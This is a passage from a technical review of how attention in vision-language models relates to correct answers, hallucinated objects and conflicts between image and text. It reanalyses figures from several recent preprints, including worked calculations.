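The measure of overlap, however, makes the result look stronger than it is. It divides the area that patch and box share by the total area they cover, so a patch that lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size has an overlap of only 0.05. S and colleagues cite a token with a causal effect of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as influential but little related to the object, yet that token could lie entirely inside the object. The overlap also depends on the object's size, which can weaken a correlation across pictures. Other influential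 tokens had no overlap and are real counterexamples. To find out how common these are, researchers could measure the share of each patch that lies inside the object and calculate the correlation separately for each picture.

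## Correlation with correct answers and hallucinations

Interventions show whether a model needs certain attention connections. Someone who only wants a warning that a particular answer may be wrong instead needs a metric whose values differ between right and wrong answers, or between real and invented objects. Researchers test a metric for this by labelling many outputs and measuring how well it separates the two groups.

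### Two measures of separation

Point-biserial correlation is ordinary correlation in which one variable has only two values, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$r = \frac{\bar m_1 - \bar m_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The metric's mean is *m̄*<sub>1</sub> for right answers and *m̄*<sub>0</sub> for wrong ones, *s* is its standard deviation over all answers, and *p* is the share of right answers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher on the metric than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

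Suppose three right answers score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and three wrong ones score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The means differ by 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.17, which gives a correlation of 0.29. The right answer has the higher score in six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

Correlation and AUROC both measure whether right answers tend to become more or less common as the score rises. If medium scores went with right answers and very low or very high scores with wrong ones, the correlation could be 0 and the AUROC 0.5, even though the score would be informative.

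### Sharp attention and correct answers

Mann and colleagues tested whether sharp attention correlates with correct answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. In each layer, they averaged the attention on the image over heads and answer tokens and rescaled it to sum to 1. They then computed its entropy, which is low when attention is sharp, and a cluster count. For the count, they kept the patches holding the top 30% of the attention, counted the groups of adjacent patches, and subtracted one, so 0 means a single focus.

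Across 3,090 pooled questions, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the cluster count (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 with entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiments and main numbers, so the two preprints count as one piece of evidence.

Mann and colleagues set out to test the intuition that an answer is trustworthy when attention concentrates on the relevant region. But neither metric uses the location of that region, and an attention sink can make both look ideal. If one background patch holds more than 30% of the attention, the cluster count is 0 no matter where the rest goes. In LLaVA, attention sharpened abruptly at layer 2 and then hardly changed for about 28 layers. Mann and colleagues interpret this as the model locking onto visual features early, but a sink that forms in layer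 2 could produce the same pattern.

One of their examples raises the same doubt. PaliGemma wrongly answered "No" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, although the entropy of its attention was only 0.321, equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 1.4 patches (own calculation). A dog normally covers many more patches, so the map might show an attention sink rather than focus on the dog.

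### What pooling can hide

The pooled set contains 1,000 yes-or-no questions from POPE, 1,000 on counting, 1,000 on spatial relations and 90 open-ended ones. Good attention need not look the same for every type of question. A question such as "Is this a rainy day?" can be answered from the overall look of the scene, without focusing on any part of it. On a picture of three baseball players, LLaVA's attention formed three clusters, in the right places for counting them, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92.

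Mann and colleagues suggest that the sharpness of attention maps relates to correctness in opposite directions for different question types, but their evidence is thin. About 15% of LLaVA's errors had near-perfect attention maps, and about 22% of its correct answers had scattered ones. Each figure needs to be compared with the rate in the other group. For example, if 40% of correct answers had near-perfect maps, sharpness would be a fairly useful sign of correctness, even though 15% of errors had such maps too.

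Pooling models can hide a relation too. In this invented example, model A usually has sharp attention and is less accurate, while model B usually has diffuse attention and is more accurate:

| | Right answers, sharp attention | Right answers, diffuse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48 of 80 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Model B | 17 of 20 (85%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Both | 65 of 100 (65%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |

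Sharp attention raises the chance of a right answer by 15 points in each model, but there is no relation in the pooled data. The real models differ in similar ways. LLaVA's attention sharpens early while PaliGemma's stays broad, and their accuracies also differ.

It is also unclear how the pooled correlation combines the three models. If each model answered all 3,090 questions, there would be 9,270 answers and a confidence interval of about ±0.020. The published interval is about ±0.035, which fits 3,090 answers (own calculation).

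Mann and colleagues also report results for each model on POPE alone, where the AUROC of attention shape was 0.503 for LLaVA, 0.505 for PaliGemma and 0.501 for Qwen2-VL. Mixing models or benchmarks therefore can't explain the failure on POPE. For these models, a sharp attention map is not a sign of a correct answer to this kind of question.

Half of POPE's questions ask about an object that is absent from the image. Sharp attention may mean that the model found the object when it is present, but that it mistook something else for the object when it is absent. Computing AUROC separately for each half would show whether opposite relations between attention and correctness cancel out in the combined score.

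PaliGemma is a partial exception to the null result. When Mann and colleagues kept only the heads with the largest direct effect on the output, the best combination of attention features explained 8% of the variation in correctness, compared with less than 1% in the other two models. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 (own calculation). Mann and colleagues describe this result as near-random, which is hard to justify at 8%, even though choosing the best of several combinations inflates the figure.

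### What a trained detector can extract

If simple summaries discard the useful part of an attention map, a classifier trained on right and wrong answers might recover it. Mann and colleagues first gave a classifier 11 features, such as entropy and fragmentation, and it predicted correctness with 52% to 55% accuracy. They call this near chance for balanced labels. But the models answered 67.6%, 78.6% and 28.8% of the questions correctly, so always guessing each model's more common outcome would be right 68% to 79% of the time. Unless they balanced the labels, the classifier did worse than this rule, and the result is weak evidence about attention.

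A second attempt was more successful. It used a small neural network that took as input the whole attention map of every layer of LLaVA, 32 × 576 = 18,432 numbers per answer. On POPE, the network's AUROC was 0.725, compared with 0.504 for entropy. The test set was a fifth of 1,000 questions, or 200, so the margin of error is roughly ±0.07 to ±0.09, depending on how many answers were wrong (own calculation). The network's result is still well above chance.

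Attention therefore carries some signal about correctness, but the network may not be detecting when LLaVA attends poorly to the image. An attention map depends on the question as well as the picture, so the network may partly be recognising kinds of questions that LLaVA tends to get wrong. A classifier given only the question's wording would show how much of the 0.725 comes from this.

Another detector used a single hidden state and reached an AUROC of 0.956, a large improvement of 0.23 over the attention network. Mann and colleagues conclude that a model's internal state indicates reliability better than its attention does. But the comparison depends on the choice of probe. A linear probe on LLaVA's last hidden state reached only 0.620, which is worse than the attention network. The difference between the two hidden-state figures is puzzling because Mann and colleagues also recommend LLaVA's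 last layer, which is layer 31 of 32 when counted from 0. The second preprint mentions a neural-network probe, which might explain the difference.

Finally, Mann and colleagues hid the 30% of image patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, and they conclude that attention is causally necessary. But hiding 30% of an image can reduce accuracy wherever the patches are, and they report no comparison with random patches. Fan and colleagues' comparison of the most- and least-attended tokens in LLaVA's middle layers is better evidence for the same point. The masking result doesn't conflict with the zero correlation, since attention can be necessary for every answer and still not differ between right and wrong ones.

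### Looking at the right place and still answering wrongly

Sharpness doesn't measure where attention falls, so a fairer test of the intuition uses pictures in which people have marked the evidence. Liu and colleagues used VisualCOT, a dataset with boxes around the region that contains the answer, and compared the attention on tokens inside and outside the boxes. In the deeper layers, tokens inside the boxes received much more attention, whether or not the model answered correctly.

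They also used AUROC to measure how well each layer finds the evidence. Here it is the probability that a random patch inside the box gets more attention than a random patch outside it:

| Model | Average of all layers | Average of the best layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
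| Gemma-3-27B | 0.69 | 0.85 |

These high values measure where the model attends, while Mann and colleagues' 0.5 concerns whether its answers are correct. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model attended to the correct text on a product, but they attribute its answer to words that often occur together in its training data.

Despite this finding, attention to the evidence may still predict errors. Suppose the evidence gets five times as much attention as the rest of the picture when the answer is right and four times as much when it is wrong. The model attends to the evidence in both cases, but the difference could still help identify errors. Liu and colleagues show the comparison as curves and give no AUROC for correctness, so their result is compatible with that of Wang, Wu and Wang, who found more attention on the evidence when models answered correctly.

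It is also somewhat unclear which answers count as wrong. Liu and colleagues include partially correct answers among the errors, and their published scores don't fit their definitions. An exact match with the reference has a word-overlap score (F1) of 1, so the average F1 can't be lower than the share of exact matches. Yet they report 38.5% exact matches and an F1 of 33.3% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. If some of the "wrong" answers were right in substance, attention for correct and wrong answers would look more similar than it should.

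Liu and colleagues also darkened the low-attention parts of the picture and asked the question again. Exact matches increased in all eight models, by 5.7 points on average, which suggests that attention had located evidence that the models did not fully use. But the attention maps for LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5, which include the model with the largest gain, came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so those gains are not evidence about the models' own attention. They also added an instruction to the prompt to use only words from the picture, which may account for part of the improvement.

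### Real and invented objects

Studies of hallucination disagree more directly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs from COCO, a collection with labelled objects. They used CHAIR, a method that checks the objects in a caption against these labels, to separate real objects from invented ones. For each object word *t*, they added up the attention on the image tokens *I* and averaged over a set of layers *L*, from 20 to 27:

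$$A_t = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L}\sum_{j \in I} a^{(l)}_{tj}$$

They chose these layers because object words attend most to the image there. Visual attention did not differ systematically between real and invented objects, and they conclude that insufficient visual attention does not cause hallucination.

Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same model and 500 COCO captions. They averaged the attention scores *s* before the softmax, over the *H* heads of a layer and all image tokens:

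$$h_t = \frac{1}{H\,|I|}\sum_{m=1}^{H}\sum_{j \in I} s^{m}_{tj}$$

They sorted about 3,000 object words by this value into nine equal-sized groups. About 28% of the objects in the lowest group were invented, compared with about 9% to 12% in the groups with more attention.

Part of the disagreement could come from the softmax, because the image share is computed after it and the mean score before it. In the kite example from the first section, a higher score for the start marker reduces the image share, but the mean score of the two image tokens stays at 0.5. The two metrics can also rank words in opposite orders. For example, one word might have a score of 5 for a single image token and −5 for the other 575, while another word has −4 for all 576. If the text tokens' exponentials add up to 10 in both cases, the image share is 0.94 for the first word and 0.51 for the second (own calculation).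 The mean score is about −4.98 for the first and −4 for the second, so the mean score ranks the second word as better grounded.

Adding the same number to the scores of all text and image tokens changes the mean score but leaves every attention weight unchanged. Some of the mean score's relationship with hallucination could therefore come from a part of the scores that doesn't affect the head's output.

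The conclusion that hallucination has nothing to do with the amount of attention is too broad, because Wang, Yang and colleagues' own results show that the layers matter. For comparison, they tested a detector by Jiang and colleagues that uses attention weights from layers 5 to 18. Of the words it flagged, 65% were invented objects, and it found 72% of all invented objects. Flagging words at random would be right 20% of the time if a fifth of the tested objects were invented, as in the model's ordinary captions, or 50% of the time if the researchers balanced the test set. The detector beats chance in both cases, so attention in the earlier layers does differ between real and invented objects.

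The two studies also compare different things. Wang, Yang and colleagues compared averages, while the difference in Jana and colleagues' data is mostly in the lowest group. If about 10.5% of the objects in each of the other eight groups were invented, the lowest group would contain 25% of all invented objects and 9% of all real ones. Even if words in that group had an image share 0.10 lower than the others, the averages for real and invented objects would differ by only 0.016 (own calculation), which is easy to miss.

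Based on the same figures, a detector that flags only the lowest group would have an AUROC of about 0.58 (own calculation). An invention rate more than twice as high is a real difference between groups, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular word is wrong.

A word's position in the caption could explain some of the correlation between low attention and hallucination. Jana and colleagues note that attention to the image weakens as a caption gets longer. Captions also tend to start with the most obvious objects and end with minor details, where mistakes are more likely. Suppose a model invents 5 of 100 objects mentioned early in captions and 25 of 100 mentioned late, and every late object gets less attention than every early one. The half with less attention would have five times as many invented objects, even if attention were unrelated to hallucination among words at the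 same position. A fair test would compare words at similar positions or check whether adding attention improves predictions based on position alone.

The studies' captions also differed. This model invented 20.4% of the objects in one set and 13.0% in the other, according to each team's reported baseline. The prompt may be one reason, since Wang, Yang and colleagues asked for a description, while Jana and colleagues' benchmark used a prompt for a detailed one.

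Jana and colleagues also shifted the model's hidden state whenever the mean score fell below a threshold, moving it just far enough to restore the score. When the model always chose its most probable next token, the share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 47.8% to 40.0%, while the share of real objects mentioned fell only from 78.9% to 77.3%. This makes it less likely that the score and hallucinations are related only by coincidence. However, the shift also changes the word's key and value vectors, so it does not isolate the effect of attention.

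More attention to the image isn't always better, either. In an example from Jana and colleagues, an older method, PAI, amplified image attention at every step, and the model then added a giraffe statue and a boat to its description of people flying kites. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that boosting image attention throughout a response does harm.

### Hallucinations that come from the image

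Models seem to invent objects even when they attend to the picture, so low attention is not a reliable warning sign. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this by masking the patches that received the most attention when the model named an invented object, then having it write the caption again. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, roughly two thirds of the invented objects disappeared, including a "cell phone" that the model had apparently seen in a dark, blurry rectangle. The rest stayed, such as a "microwave" in a kitchen without one, and the model's attention moved to other patches.

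If this division is right, in most of these hallucinations the model uses the image but misreads it, so there is no reason to expect low attention to the image. A metric of total attention might detect the microwave but would probably miss the phone. The two-to-one ratio is uncertain, though, because a model may drop a word for unrelated reasons when it rewrites a caption. Masking the same number of random patches would show how often that happens.

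Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore use attention only to choose which patches to inspect. They take the three image tokens that receive the most attention, translate their vectors into words with the logit lens, and flag the object if none of these words is close to it in meaning. Of the flagged objects, 79% were invented, and the method found 80% of all invented objects. Both figures are better than those of the detector based on the amount of attention. The location of a model's attention can thus help detect hallucinations even in layers where the amount of attention does not.

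Attention to the image was also nearly the same for real and invented objects in a diffusion model. These models start with a response of all blanks and fill them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) used one such model, LaViDa-LLaDA, to describe 500 COCO images in 128 steps. They measured attention from each object word to the image in layers 8, 16 and 24, at the step when the word became final. The mean weight per image token was 0.0005 for both real and invented objects, and the entropy was 4.40 in one group and 4.41 in the other.

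The means are less conclusive than they look because 0.00046 and 0.00054 would both round to 0.0005, although they differ by 17%. Atabuzzaman and Thomas also caution that averaging over all patches may be too coarse to detect a failure in one place.

The labels were good enough for another signal, the step at which a word became final, to help distinguish invented objects from real ones. In the two diffusion models tested, invented objects became final 22 to 26 steps later than real ones, and the step number alone had an AUROC of 0.699 in LaViDa-LLaDA. The models therefore produced the two kinds of words differently, but the difference was not visible in these attention averages.

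### Moving a detector to another dataset

A detector with a good AUROC can still fail on new data because it needs a threshold, which may not suit the new scores. In the example with six answers, a threshold of 0.45 accepts two right answers and one wrong one. If every score is half as large on another dataset, the AUROC is still 0.67, but the same threshold accepts nothing. Longer prompts or more image tokens can easily shift an attention metric in this way. The problem is worse if the relation between the metric and correctness changes, as it might between questions about a single object and questions about a whole scene.

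There is little direct evidence on how well attention-based error detectors transfer. Mann and colleagues report the AUROC of 0.725 only for LLaVA on POPE. They did test hidden states and the model's confidence in its answer on two further datasets, VQAv2 (general questions about photographs) and TextVQA (questions about text in photographs):

| Model | Signal | POPE | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
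| LLaVA-1.5-7B | hidden state | 0.956 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | confidence | 0.541 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
| PaliGemma-3B | hidden state | 0.738 | 0.795 | 0.806 |
| PaliGemma-3B | confidence | 0.554 | 0.892 | 0.859 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | hidden state | 0.971 | 0.778 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | confidence | 0.532 | 0.892 | 0.774 |

Qwen2-VL's confidence is almost useless as a predictor on POPE but predicts better than its hidden states on VQAv2. If signals this strong depend so much on the dataset, the attention network's result on POPE is a poor guide to its performance on other datasets. A fourth dataset, LLaVA-Bench, adds little. One preprint gives the same hidden-state values for it as for POPE in all three models, while the other gives PaliGemma 0.834 instead of 0.738. LLaVA-Bench also has only 90 questions, so holding out a fifth of them would leave 18 for testing.

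The ability to find evidence seems to transfer better. Liu and colleagues used 100 examples from TextVQA to choose the best layers, then tested those layers on TextVQA and three other datasets. After they removed isolated peaks and smoothed the maps, the average AUROC for finding the marked region was between 0.79 and 0.85, depending on the model. However, all four datasets require reading text in images, so the tasks are fairly similar.

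Jana and colleagues chose their threshold on POPE's yes-or-no questions and then used it for captions, where it helped to reduce hallucinations in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. Each model needed its own threshold and layers. They evaluated the captions after the correction, so the result shows that the whole method transfers, but it doesn't show how accurately the threshold identifies invented objects.

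A detector also has to measure attention at a token where it is informative. One built for short answers may measure it at the token that produces the answer. In a model that writes out its reasoning first, like the one Wang, Wu and Wang studied, the selected heads no longer attend preferentially to the evidence at that point, so the detector would barely distinguish an answer based on the picture from a guess.

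Researchers could test transfer directly by training the attention network on POPE, fixing its weights and threshold, and running it on counting questions and captions. They should compare it with a detector that receives only the question type and the word's position. If the two perform equally well, the attention weights add nothing to what question type and word position already predict.

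## Tests that remove or contradict the image

A model can answer correctly without relying on the image. Two kinds of experiment test this reliance more directly than accuracy does. In a removal test, researchers ask a question with and without its image and record how much the answers change. In a conflict test, they add text that contradicts the image and record whether the answer follows the text or the image. Neither test uses attention weights, so both can serve as independent checks on an attention metric.

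### What each test can miss

Removing an image creates an unnatural input. A model asked "What colour is the bus?" without a picture may refuse to answer or ignore the requested format, which lowers its accuracy for reasons other than the lost visual information. A blank grey image keeps the number of tokens the same, but it is still a picture, so the model may answer "grey".

Removing the image can lower accuracy by less than the share of questions the model used the image to answer, because the model can still guess some of them correctly. If a model uses the image to correctly answer a third of the questions and can only guess among four options without it, it will still get a quarter of those questions right on average. Its accuracy therefore falls by 25 points instead of 33 (own calculation).

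A removal test can also miss reliance when the text contains the same information as the image. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) asked four open-weight models about photographs and gave them a short document with each question. When the document contained the correct answer, accuracy was 93% to 94% with sharp photographs and 95% to 97% with heavily blurred ones, which suggests that the models didn't need the photographs. But when the document was false and the photograph sharp, InternVL3-8B still answered 54% of the questions correctly, so it evidently does use images.

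Conflict tests avoid this problem because the picture and the text support different answers, but they have other weaknesses. A model may follow the text because the picture is hard to read, or because it tends to give one of the two answers regardless of which source supports it. Following the text also isn't clearly a mistake unless the prompt specifies which source to trust. Finally, the test records only which source the answer matches, so a model that extracts the right colour from the picture but answers with the colour in the text gets the same score as one that never processed the picture.

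### Removing the image at high and low MDI

Wu and colleagues ran a removal test with LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMMU-Pro. They sorted the questions by MDI, which compares attention per text token with attention per image token, and divided them into five groups of equal size. The lowest and highest groups had these results:

| MDI | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image | Benefit of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
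| 0.7–1.8 | 15% | 20% | −5 points |
| 6.0–15.6 | 30% | 10% | +20 points |

The researchers conclude that the model neglects images most on the questions where they matter most, but urge caution because the evidence comes from one model and one benchmark.

The same numbers also support nearly the opposite conclusion, that the model's answers depended on the image most in the group with the highest MDI. Removing the image reduced performance most in that group. If a high MDI meant that the model wasn't using the image, removing it should have made little difference.

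The drop in accuracy when an image is removed measures only how much the tested model used the image. Wu and colleagues instead treat it as a measure of how much the question requires the image. If a question requires the image but the model ignores it completely, removing the image changes nothing, and the question appears not to need it. A removal test on a single model therefore can't identify the most neglected images.

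A model with a high MDI could still rely strongly on the image. For instance, image information could reach the answer indirectly through the question's words, and the MDI counts attention to those words as attention to text.

The other is the length of the question. LLaVA-1.5 always uses 576 image tokens, so picture size can't affect the MDI here, but the number of text tokens can. If the model divides its attention equally between image and text, the MDI is 11.5 for a text of 50 tokens and 1.8 for a text of 320 tokens (own calculation). The first value falls in the highest MDI group and the second at the top of the lowest. Short questions also tend to reveal less about the answer, so a model would need the image more. Sorting by MDI may therefore partly sort questions by length, and length could explain the pattern even if the model doesn't neglect the image.

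Researchers could test which of the two readings is correct by strengthening attention to the image on questions from every group, without changing the number of tokens. Accuracy should improve most in the group with the highest MDI if the model neglects the image at high MDI, but the improvement should be unrelated to the MDI if the metric doesn't measure neglect. The intervention would have to target particular words, as Gupta and colleagues' successful intervention did.

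A test that needs fewer resources would use a stronger model to find questions that it answers correctly only when given the image. If a higher MDI means that LLaVA neglects the image more, then among such questions of equal length, LLaVA should make more mistakes on those where its MDI is higher.

Whether these differences could be due to chance depends partly on the group sizes, but Wu and colleagues report neither those nor error bars. All four accuracies in the table are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 questions per group. In that case, the 5-point gain would come from one question and the 20-point loss from four. Even if the model lost four correct answers and gained none, a paired test would give a *p*-value of 0.125 (own calculation). If the groups instead had several hundred questions each and the percentages were rounded, the 20-point loss would be far beyond chance.

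Two other figures suggest that the groups don't cover the whole benchmark or that they use a different version of the index. The model's accuracy on all of MMMU-Pro is 33.23%, so the three middle groups would have to average about 40% to reach it (own calculation). The boundaries between the groups also imply an average MDI between about 3 and 6, which matches none of the values reported for this model's early, middle or late layers. The late-layer average is at least as high as the largest single value in the groups. Wu and colleagues don't say which layers they used to form the groups.

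They also compare two biology questions given to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the first, the MDI was 2.3, the image received 54% of the attention, and the model correctly identified hair-like structures in a micrograph. In the second, the MDI was 7.1, the image received 28% of the attention, and the model misidentified a labelled part of a neuron. The ratio of image to text tokens was about 2.7 in both cases (own calculation), so it doesn't explain this difference. But two selected examples can't establish a trend, and in the grouped data the model answered correctly twice as often in the highest group as in the lowest.

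### Choosing between a picture and a text

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, argue that removal tests fail to reflect how models process images and text together. They built MC², a conflict test that covers eight types of task and pairs each of 2,000 photographs with a text that supports a different answer. In one example, the photograph shows a cake shaped like a fire truck, but the text describes a police car.

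The model chooses between the two answers twice, once with the options in each order, and the researchers discard choices that change with the order. The Vision Ratio is the share of the remaining answers that follow the image. Every model was over 95% accurate when it received only the image or only the text, so a preference for one source shouldn't result from a complete failure to understand the other.

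Most of the 20 open-weight models preferred the text. The Vision Ratio ranged from 8.5% for LLaVA-1.6-7B to 81.5% for InternVL3-78B, and it rose with model size within each family. It also varied greatly by task (own calculation from the published scores):

| Model | Sport | Objects | Colour | Counting | Sentiment | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25% | 40% | 12% | 1% | 2% | 13% |
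| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 47% | 58% | 44% | 3% | 3% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84% | 85% | 78% | 57% | 21% | 60% |
| InternVL3-78B | 97% | 96% | 90% | 84% | 78% | 81% |

LLaVA-OneVision-7B mostly follows the image for objects and follows the text on almost every counting question. These four models rank in the same order on all five tasks, but their overall averages are far apart. Models with similar averages can rank differently from task to task. GPT-4o-mini, the one closed model in the study, has an overall Vision Ratio of 61%, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It follows the image in 68% of sentiment cases, compared with 21% for Qwen, and in 25% of counting cases, compared with 57% for Qwen.

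Zhang, Ma and colleagues also claim that attention gives rise to these preferences. They computed the ratio of visual attention to total attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and report that its trends closely match those of the Vision Ratio. They give no correlation coefficient. Two models also provide very little evidence of a relation across models, since a random metric would rank them correctly half the time. If their averages are per token, the ratio is also a version of the MDI and depends on the number of image tokens.

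Their steering experiment is better evidence that attention and preference change together. Adding a vector to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hidden states to push the model towards the text raised the share of answers that followed the text from 35.4% to 63.6%. In one example they examined closely, attention to the text increased in the layers after the change. However, the attention increase resulted from the change to the hidden states, so it could be a by-product of the new preference rather than its cause.

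### Attention and answers that follow the text

Basavaraj and Chandel tested the link between attention and conflict on individual questions. They used 2,000 questions about objects, attributes and spatial relations, each with a document that made a similar but false claim, such as naming another animal. They measured attention at the last token of the prompt and calculated the image's share of the attention to the image and the text after it. This leaves out the tokens before the image, which removes the most common attention sinks. They averaged this share over the layers and calculated the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen answer that follows the text has a lower image share than a randomly chosen answer that follows the image.

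| Model | Answers that follow the text | AUROC | Change in late-layer image share when the document is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 35% | 0.69 | +0.038 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 62% | 0.71 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 47% | 0.77 | +0.039 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 70% | 0.77 | −0.010 |

With this many answers, the margin of error is about ±0.02 to ±0.03 (own calculation), so all four values are well above chance. The share of attention a model gives to the image rather than the text is a simple measure, but it helps predict which source the answer will follow. Mann and colleagues' results for the sharpness of attention, by contrast, were at chance level.

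The cause of this relationship is less clear. Questions about spatial relations may be harder to answer from the picture and may also come with longer documents. A longer document lowers the image share, and a harder picture makes the model more likely to rely on the text, so a low image share could accompany answers that follow the text even if attention had no influence on the choice. The last token may also attend to the text because the model has already selected the text's answer. Basavaraj and Chandel draw no causal conclusion from the attention results.

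The last column of the table shows why comparing the image's share of attention between datasets can mislead. Basavaraj and Chandel gave the models the same photograph and question with either a correct or a false document, so the prompts differed only in the claimed answer. In three of the four models, attention to the image increased when the document was false, yet InternVL3's accuracy fell from 93% to 54%. Among questions with false documents, a higher image share is associated with answers that follow the image. But between a dataset of correct documents and one of false documents, InternVL3 would contradict the image more often on the one with the higher image share.

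Some answers that appear to follow the text reflect a preference for a particular word. To detect this, Basavaraj and Chandel matched questions into 816 pairs. If one question has a picture of a cat and a document that mentions a dog, its partner swaps the two animals. A model that answers "cat" both times isn't consistently following either source.

| Model | Follows the text in both | Follows the image in both | Gives the same answer in both |
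|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 56% | 16% | 28% |

Basavaraj and Chandel write that an ordinary conflict test would count all the pairs in the last column as following the text. It would count only half of these answers that way, because "cat" matches the picture in one item and the document in the other, but that is still enough to distort a measured preference. The pairs could also improve the attention test, because they hold the type of question and the two candidate answers constant. When a model gives the same answer to both items in a pair, researchers could check whether its image share is higher for the item in which that answer matches the picture.

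### Separating preference from difficulty

Even if a model can answer from either source alone, it may be much more certain of one answer than the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, argue that this difference in certainty causes much of the apparent preference for one source. They paired pictures of coloured shapes with contradictory texts and varied the difficulty of the picture and the text separately. An easy picture contains a single large shape, while a hard one hides a small shape among 70 others. An easy text states the colour, while a hard one describes it as the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings.

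For each item, they gave the model the text alone and the picture alone, and measured the entropy of its answer, which is low when the model is certain. With *H*<sub>t</sub> for the text and *H*<sub>v</sub> for the picture, the relative uncertainty is

$$\Delta H = \frac{2\,(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

It ranges from −2 to 2 and is negative when the model is more certain about the text. For example, entropies of 0.3 for the text and 0.9 for the picture give −1.

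All six models tested became steadily less likely to follow the text as the text became more uncertain relative to the picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues define a model's balance point as the value of Δ*H* at which it follows each source half the time, and they treat this value as the model's inherent preference. A model with a balance point of −1 follows the picture until it is considerably more certain about the text than about the picture.

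Ranking models by balance point can reverse their ranking by raw percentages. Qwen2-VL followed the picture more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but mainly because more of these pictures were easy for it relative to the texts. Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point, so it has the stronger preference for the picture at equal certainty.

This matters for any claim that a preference is independent of the dataset. A model might follow the text on 80% of the items where the text is easier and on 30% of those where the picture is easier. With that same rule, it would follow the text 70% of the time on a dataset where the text is easier for 80% of the items, but only 40% of the time on one where the text is easier for 20% (own calculation). Similar percentages on several datasets might likewise mean only that the datasets have a similar mix of easy and hard items.

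The 95% accuracy requirement in MC² doesn't solve this, because a model can answer correctly whether it gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 or 0.99. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.964 between ten models' Vision Ratios and their average scores on visual benchmarks. They present this as a reason to use the ratio as an indicator of visual ability. The correlation also suggests that the ratio partly measures how well a model understands pictures, which the accuracy requirement was supposed to rule out.

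Basavaraj and Chandel use a different way to separate a model's preference for the picture or the document from the strength of the evidence in each. They measure, in log-odds, how strongly the picture alone and the document alone favour each answer, then estimate how much weight the model gives each source when it has both. An ideal observer, which adds up independent evidence, would give both a weight of 1. Suppose the picture favours one answer by 3 log-odds units and the document favours the other by 2. The ideal observer would choose the picture's answer with a probability of 73%. The probability is 81% with InternVL3's weights of 0.90 for the picture and 0.61 for the document, and 55% with LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B's weights of 0.59 and 0.78 (own calculation).

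By this method, Qwen2-VL weights text and image almost equally, with a text-to-image weight ratio of 0.94, although its average odds in the conflict test clearly favoured the image. This apparent preference came mostly from stronger visual evidence, which agrees with Zhang, Wang and colleagues' findings for the same model family on coloured shapes.

The adjustment also matters for another of Basavaraj and Chandel's results. They report that models changed 35% to 71% of their correct answers when a false document replaced the correct one, and call this a grounding illusion. But the original answers could have come from the correct document rather than the image. Without any document, the models answered only about 68% to 75% of questions correctly (own calculation from the paper's results for a method that falls back on the image), so for at least a quarter of the questions, a model had no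 correct answer from the image to change.

Differences in difficulty may also explain part of the text bias in newer models. *MIBench* (Miao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired each picture question with five different texts, including a helpful, an unrelated and a misleading one, and each text question with five different pictures. Closed models gave the same answer in all five versions for about 50% of the picture questions and about 80% of the text questions. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards text, but the picture questions were also harder for these models, and uncertain answers change more easily whatever accompanies the question. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 64% on the picture questions and 80% on the text questions.

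Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the balance point varied significantly when they repeated their analysis on four MC² tasks and on pictures of three-dimensional objects, although they describe it as stable. They attribute the variation to the characteristics of each dataset and describe the shifts as preferences for specific types of data. Across all the datasets, models followed a source less as it became relatively more uncertain. Part of the variation may come from the use of entropy, which measures how certain a model is but not whether its certainty is justified. If a model is overconfident about texts in one dataset and about pictures in another, its balance point will differ between them.

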